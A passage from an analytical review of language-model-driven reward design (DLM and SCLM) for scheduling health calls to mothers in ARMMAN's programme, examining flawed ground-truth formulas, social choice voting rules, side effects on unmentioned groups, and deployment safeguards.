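In the Marathi example, by contrast, the model chose a candidate that weighted Marathi speakers 36 to 1 over one that weighted them 2 to 1. Behari and colleagues count this as a success because 36 to 1 is nearer to their own ratio, though 2 to 1 fits the wording of the goal better. The outcomes again barely differed, with Marathi speakers receiving 83.1% of engagement under the heavier weighting and 81.7% under the lighter one.

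A model that copied the reward weights from the solved example in the prompt would also earn credit, even though the goal doesn't imply the ratio between them. A better test would state one goal at several strengths, such as "slightly", "strongly" and "only", and check that the favoured group's share of calls rises in that order.

### The proof about weights

The proof by Behari and colleagues that a transformer could find good weights (their Proposition 1) assumes that the model already knows the relevant features, which the precision figures give reason to doubt for some goals. It also assumes that the model's rating of the outcome never falls as the weights get closer to the right ones. This has a deeper problem, because only the ratio between weights affects the schedule. Take the ground truth for the oldest women, with weights 0.1 and 2:

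1. Double both weights, to 0.2 and 4. The schedule stays the same, so a judge who sees only the outcome must still give it the top rating.
2. Now try 0.2 and 0.1, which makes an engaged week among the oldest worth only 1.5 times anyone else's. Compared with the doubled pair, the first weight is just as close to the ground truth, and the second is closer (off by 1.9 instead of 2).
3. By assumption, the rating can't be lower, so this pair must get the top rating too.

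The same steps work for any two positive weights, once they are scaled down far enough. Therefore, only a judge who rates every weighting equally meets the assumption, and that judge can't help choose weights. Fixing one weight in advance and searching only for the other would avoid the contradiction.

### When the goal and the formula disagree

One of the 16 ground-truth rewards appears to be wrong. The goal is to favour women who "likely work early in the morning and late at night". The formula rewards those who prefer calls from 8:30 to 10:30 in the morning or from 12:30 to 3:30 in the afternoon, and ignores the 7:30 to 9:30 evening slot in the feature list. An indexing error seems more likely than a deliberate choice, because a midday call might suit a woman who works at both ends of the day, but a morning call would not.

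The earlier draft has the same formula and includes ten reward functions that the model wrote for this goal. Six of them reward exactly the early-morning and late-evening slots, which is the natural reading of the goal, but their precision against the faulty formula is only 0.5. DLM's 0.42 on this goal in the final paper may therefore be low partly because the formula penalizes correct answers, and its score of 0.87 measures agreement with a formula that doesn't match the request.

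The low-income goal, which targets the bottom 12.5% of the income distribution, is ambiguous in a different way. The prompt lists eight income brackets but doesn't give the number of women in each, so the model can't identify the poorest eighth. The ground truth rewards only one of the eight brackets, which suggests that Behari and colleagues were counting brackets instead of women. They chose the bracket from 0 to 5,000 rather than the one labelled "no income", so a model that read the labels literally would pick "no income" and get no credit.

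In the draft, Behari and colleagues worded a version of this goal awkwardly, calling the lowest incomes very important and then telling the model to "focus heavily on the top 12.5%". At least six of the ten printed reward functions favour the highest earners, and two of these subtract points when the poorest women are engaged. Behari and colleagues present these as the functions behind the draft's results, where the goal scored 0.74 without reflection and 0.96 with it, compared with 0.72 for the default. If reward functions aimed at the richest women can do this well on a goal about the poorest, the score is a poor check on whom a formula favours, whereas reading the formula would have exposed the mistake at once.

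Behari and colleagues accept that unclear goals may need further human input, and say that DLM needs testing in Indian languages. CeRAI's *LLM-based Fine Tuning of Restless Multi-armed Bandits for Public Health*, a project at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, aims to measure the bias that arises when people use such a system in several languages, including those with little training data, and to look for ways to reduce it. Conflicting goals are a separate difficulty. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2025) examines the trade-offs between groups that a new reward function can cause.

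## Conflicting goals, effects on other groups, and safeguards

A health worker may want the calls to favour two groups at once, such as older women and women with low incomes. The two groups overlap only partly and the number of calls stays the same, so more calls to one group can mean fewer for the other. DLM leaves this trade-off to the language model. In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Tambe and colleagues found that the model handles it poorly.

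When asked to favour older women and women with little schooling, DLM chose a reward function that clearly favoured one group over the other. When asked to favour older women and women with low incomes, it chose one that harmed one group and strongly helped the other, even though another candidate was at least as good for both groups and better for one. Passing over a better candidate is a clear mistake, which a stronger language model might make less often. But the requests didn't specify how to divide the calls between the groups, and no model can work that out from the request alone.

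Groups the user never mentioned can also lose out. When Verma and colleagues asked DLM to favour women with low incomes, engagement rose in that group and fell among highly educated women. Income and education are correlated, so moving calls towards one group moved them away from the other. A user who checked only the income figures would have missed the fall in engagement among highly educated women.

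### The Social Choice Language Model

The Social Choice Language Model (SCLM) takes the final choice away from the language model:

1. The language model writes 20 candidate reward functions, in five rounds of four, much as in DLM.
2. Each clause of the request, such as "prioritize older beneficiaries", gives every candidate a score.
3. A rule chosen by the user combines the scores and picks the winner.

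The idea comes from social choice theory, which studies how to combine many voters' preferences into one decision. Here, the clauses take the place of voters. In an invented example, candidate X scores 9 on one clause and 1 on another, while candidate Y scores 5 and 4 on the same clauses.

| Rule | X (9, 1) | Y (5, 4) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum ("utilitarian") | 10 | 9 | X |
| Product ("Nash") | 9 | 20 | Y |
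| Minimum ("egalitarian") | 1 | 4 | Y |

Neither candidate is better on both clauses, so both are "Pareto-optimal". *VORTEX* proves that its method converges to Pareto-optimal solutions, but that would not determine whether to choose X or Y. With SCLM, the user has to make that choice openly, by choosing a rule before seeing the winner.

The wording of the request still matters. If the user states the second goal twice, as "low-income women" and "poor women", the sum becomes 11 for X and 13 for Y, so Y wins. Repeating a goal does not change the result under the minimum rule. Verma and colleagues suggest extending SCLM to requests from several users. Those users would then have a reason to repeat their goals. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) lists strategic human feedback among the problems that still need study.

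Verma and colleagues tried two ways of scoring candidates. In one, the language model rates each candidate from 1 to 5 on each clause. In the other, DLM writes a separate reward function for each clause. The software then simulates every candidate's schedule and measures how much more reward it yields under each function than the default schedule does. They warn that these simulations can require a lot of computation, and offer the language model's ratings as a quicker alternative.

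The simulator's scores are only as good as DLM's single-clause reward functions. In one printed example, the goal is to favour young mothers and the answer is s × (feature 7), but the accompanying list defines feature 7 as schooling to between sixth and ninth grade. Feature 7 meant ages 10 to 20 in DLM's original list, so the answer may be left over from an older prompt. If SCLM used such a function, it would score every candidate by the wrong group of women.

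Simulator scores can also be negative, which breaks the product rule. A candidate that leaves both groups 20% worse off would score (−20) × (−20) = 400 and rank above one that leaves both 5% better off, which would score 25. Verma and colleagues define their rules only for positive scores and don't explain how they handle negative ones.

### A bound on the damage from wrong scores

Verma and colleagues prove that moderate errors in the scores can do only limited damage. Suppose every observed score lies between α times the true score and the true score divided by α, where α is at most 1. Let the combined score be the average, the geometric mean or the minimum, depending on the rule. It then has the same error limits, and the proof takes three steps:

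1. The winner's true combined score is at least α times its observed one.
2. The winner's observed score is at least as high as that of the truly best candidate, or it wouldn't have won.
3. The best candidate's observed score is at least α times its true one.

The winner therefore achieves at least α² of the best possible score, so the loss is at most 1 − α², or 19% when α = 0.9. In the example above, X has a true average of 5 and Y has a true average of 4.5. Errors of this size could make X appear to average 4.5 and Y appear to average 5. The sum rule would then pick Y, for a loss of 10%, which is within the bound.

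The bound offers little reassurance in practice. It requires positive scores, but the simulator's scores are gains or losses relative to the default, so they can be negative. Applying the bound to engagement itself would solve that problem, but a 19% loss of engagement would cancel almost any gain in the tests. Verma and colleagues also give no estimate of α, and the bound covers only the candidates the language model wrote.

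### Results on two-part goals

The tests simulated 2,100 beneficiaries and 210 calls a week for 12 weeks. The only features were age, income and education. Each of the 12 goals combined the high or low end of one feature with the high or low end of another, and Verma and colleagues ran each goal on 15 simulated populations. They also gave DLM the Whittle index and 20 candidates, which made it a stronger baseline than the original version.

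They measured the change in each favoured group's engagement compared with the default reward. In the main analysis, "low income" means only the lowest bracket. They also tried a wider definition that covers the lowest three, and did the same for the other features.

| Method | Sum of both changes | Worse-off group | Sum, wider reading | Worse-off group, wider reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLM | +6.2% | −5.3% | −8.7% | −7.7% |
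| SCLM, simulator scores, sum | +21.5% | +2.2% | −3.4% | −4.4% |
| SCLM, simulator scores, product | +20.6% | +2.1% | −4.4% | −4.9% |
| SCLM, simulator scores, minimum | +11.5% | +2.1% | −0.4% | −2.0% |
| SCLM, language-model scores, sum | +8.7% | −6.5% | −8.3% | −6.8% |
| SCLM, language-model scores, product | −0.7% | −9.9% | −10.5% | −8.1% |
| SCLM, language-model scores, minimum | +8.2% | −1.6% | −9.5% | −7.1% |

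Under DLM, one favoured group gained 11.5% on average while the other lost 5.3%. When SCLM used simulator scores, both groups gained on average under all three rules.

Simulating the outcomes mattered more for that improvement than the choice of voting rule. Verma and colleagues write that SCLM still beats DLM when it uses language-model scores, but with the sum or product rule, this version left the worse-off group with a bigger loss than DLM did.

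The minimum rule is meant to protect the worse-off group, but on the main measure that group did no better under it than under the sum rule. The minimum rule narrowed the gap only because the better-off group gained about 9% instead of 19%. On the wider reading, the minimum rule did protect the worse-off group better than the sum rule.

The results change most when "low income" is read more widely, to mean the bottom three brackets. Every figure is then negative, so a health worker who meant this would, on average, have done better to keep the default. But the methods rank in much the same order, and Verma and colleagues describe the trends as very similar.

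The prompt may be partly responsible. Its worked example, for women who are older and rich, is s × (oldest age band and top income bracket), which gives everyone else a weight of zero. A reward function that copies this pattern also gives everyone else a Whittle index of zero. Once the small favoured group has been called, the remaining calls go to women tied at zero, regardless of how much a call would help them. DLM's original example avoided this by keeping a weight of 0.1 for everyone.

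### Synthetic call effects

Because ARMMAN's records contain so few service calls, Verma and colleagues used real data for how women behave without a call and invented the effect of calling. In one of their three datasets, the average effect on the probability of engagement is

0.8 × age − 1.5 × income + 1 × education

with each feature apparently scaled from 0 to 1. Calls therefore work best for older, poorer and better-educated women, and can make a rich woman less likely to listen. A request to favour women with little schooling goes against the formula from the start.

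The other two datasets raise the weight on age or education to 10. With these weights, a call to a woman in the middle of all three ranges would add 4.75 to her probability of engaging the following week. A probability can't exceed 1, so the software must cap or rescale the effect. If it caps the effect, a call makes most women certain to engage.

Real calls have much weaker effects than those assumed in the SCLM tests. In the WHIRL simulation, which used real records, extra calls to women with little schooling barely raised their listening. The gains and harms in the SCLM tests are therefore probably much larger than ARMMAN would see. The comparison between methods is more reliable than the percentages, though it could also change with realistic call effects.

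### Protecting groups that the request doesn't mention

SCLM can also treat side effects as clauses. If a user adds "do not change the distribution for education", the software compares how engagement is spread across education levels under the candidate and under the default. It measures the difference with the earth mover's distance, which is the least shifting, counted by quantity and distance, needed to turn one distribution into the other. A user can also add a clause to maximize total engagement.

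Verma and colleagues tested these clauses on 18 goals (the 12 two-part goals and six single ones) with the sum rule and simulator scores. For two-part goals, the gain is again the sum of the two groups' gains.

| Method | Gain for favoured groups | Unintended shift | Change in total engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLM | 6.8% | 0.302 | −6.2% |
| DLM, asked to avoid shifts | −0.3% | 0.276 | – |
| DLM, asked to maximise the total | 3.4% | – | −5.7% |
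| SCLM | 13.1% | 0.316 | −5.4% |
| SCLM with shift clauses | 15.4% | 0.099 | – |
| SCLM with total clause | 8.9% | – | −3.9% |
| SCLM with both | 11.5% | – | −3.9% |

Prompting DLM to protect other groups barely reduced the unintended shift in engagement and eliminated the gain. Without extra clauses, SCLM shifted engagement about as much as DLM did, so it protects only the groups that somebody names. Adding the shift clauses to SCLM reduced the unintended shift by about two-thirds.

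The shift clauses also raised the gain from 13.1% to 15.4%, which is odd because an extra requirement can't improve the result on the original goal when the set of candidates is fixed and the scores are perfect. The difference may be due to chance, since each figure has a standard error of about 0.9, or the scores may imperfectly reflect what the favoured groups gain.

A shift clause also makes the default distribution the one to preserve, but ARMMAN's staff were unhappy with the default because it gave similar priority to women at very different levels of risk. If low-income women tend to have less schooling, a rule against changing the education distribution could limit the change the user wants.

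Total engagement fell in every version for which Verma and colleagues report it. Any priority involves some loss, but without a figure for total engagement when no calls are made, readers cannot tell how much of the calls' benefit this loss cancels.

A fixed limit would protect the total more firmly than a clause that other clauses can outweigh. In *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia*, Tambe's group and Ethiopian health officials use such a limit to plan which rural health posts to upgrade. A language model divides the upgrades among districts according to written advice. A standard algorithm that maximises the population within two hours' walk makes a share *g* of the choices. With the method's other setting at its strictest, the plan is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − e^(−g) of the best possible coverage, which is 63% for g = 1, 39% for g = 0.5 and 0% for g = 0.

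The main comparison in that study used g = 0, so any plan would have met its guarantee. Coverage fell as the plans followed the advice more closely. The researchers justify the drop by the extra knowledge that human experts bring, but Gemini wrote the advice. The principle would still suit ARMMAN. For instance, SCLM could discard any candidate that lowers total engagement by more than 2% before applying the user's rule.

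### Safeguards around DLM

Behari and colleagues list many safeguards, but most describe how they ran their own study, and few would restrain a programme that adopted the tool.

The researchers tested DLM only in simulation, and say that any real use would first need thorough field testing and approval from the relevant ethics boards. ARMMAN's ethics board approved both the research on ARMMAN's data and the fixed-goal trial by Dasgupta and colleagues. A board can review a trial plan in advance, but DLM is meant to let staff change priorities quickly. Unless the board also limits what staff may ask for, new instructions would get no independent review.

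The remaining safeguard is the health experts, whom Behari and colleagues expect to monitor the state-feature distributions and intervene. But DLM's loop doesn't pause for their approval, and the distributions alone may not show which women a formula favours. PRIORITY2REWARD's charts, together with the formula itself, would be a better basis for approval. A check in the expert's own language also matters, because the tests used only English prompts.

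The rules on data are easier to enforce. ARMMAN obtained each woman's consent before collecting her data, removed identifying details, and gave the researchers read-only access for research purposes. These rules protect privacy, but they leave open whether a woman who shared her age and income also agreed to have them used to decide her place in the queue.

ARMMAN doesn't record caste or religion, so a reward function can't use them directly. But it can use spoken language, which Behari and colleagues describe as an important indicator of ethnicity in the Indian subcontinent. One of their 16 goals favours Hindi speakers and another favours middle-aged Marathi speakers. There may be good reasons for such a goal, for example if the recorded messages work badly in one language, but it needs closer review than a goal about call times. Behari and colleagues hid seven sensitive features from the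 model and could have hidden language too. Without caste and religion data, however, nobody can use these records to check whether a new reward function takes calls away from a minority.

Whatever the reward function, every woman still receives the automated messages and can request a service call through a free missed-call line. However, not everyone listens to the messages. In the first field trial, engagement fell in the comparison group even though its members received the same messages and could request calls.

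The most important safeguard is to use DLM only for separate, additional calls to underrepresented groups, as Behari and colleagues intend. If ARMMAN kept its existing calls on the default reward and steered only the extra ones, no group would lose calls. But the DLM and SCLM experiments both steer the whole weekly budget. In their ethics statement, Verma and colleagues say that changing the rewards "only improves the quality of service calls", although their own tables show groups losing engagement. The software could enforce the safeguard with two separate budgets, and simulating this setup would be more relevant to ARMMAN than the existing simulations.

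These last two protections depend on ARMMAN's programme and wouldn't automatically carry over to other uses. In another version of *Balancing Act*, Verma and colleagues propose the same kind of language interface for security work, such as assigning air marshals to flights, but a route that loses its marshal has no equivalent of the weekly message.

### Deployment and human control

None of the papers on DLM, SCLM or their successors reports a field trial. In their 2026 account of the finished SAHELI project, Verma and colleagues mention using language models to steer allocation only as follow-on research.

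In that account, which Tambe also co-wrote, the group says that the software should provide the schedule and the health worker should provide empathy, cultural sensitivity and good advice. Health workers therefore control the conversation but not the list of names. A language layer could give them some control over the list as well, depending on who is allowed to write the instructions. Behari and colleagues mostly have public-health experts in mind, while *Balancing Act* refers to grassroots health workers. Experts and health workers may want different things, and a manager's instruction could override what a health worker has learned from years of calls.

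The experiments provide little evidence of what either group would ask for. Behari and colleagues consulted ARMMAN about their 16 goals, but Verma and colleagues generated theirs from a template, and Kim and colleagues used a language model as the judge because human labels were too expensive. Behari and colleagues call for participatory design and democratic criteria for allocation. They point out that beneficiaries can refuse a call, but these women have no say in which groups the system prioritizes.
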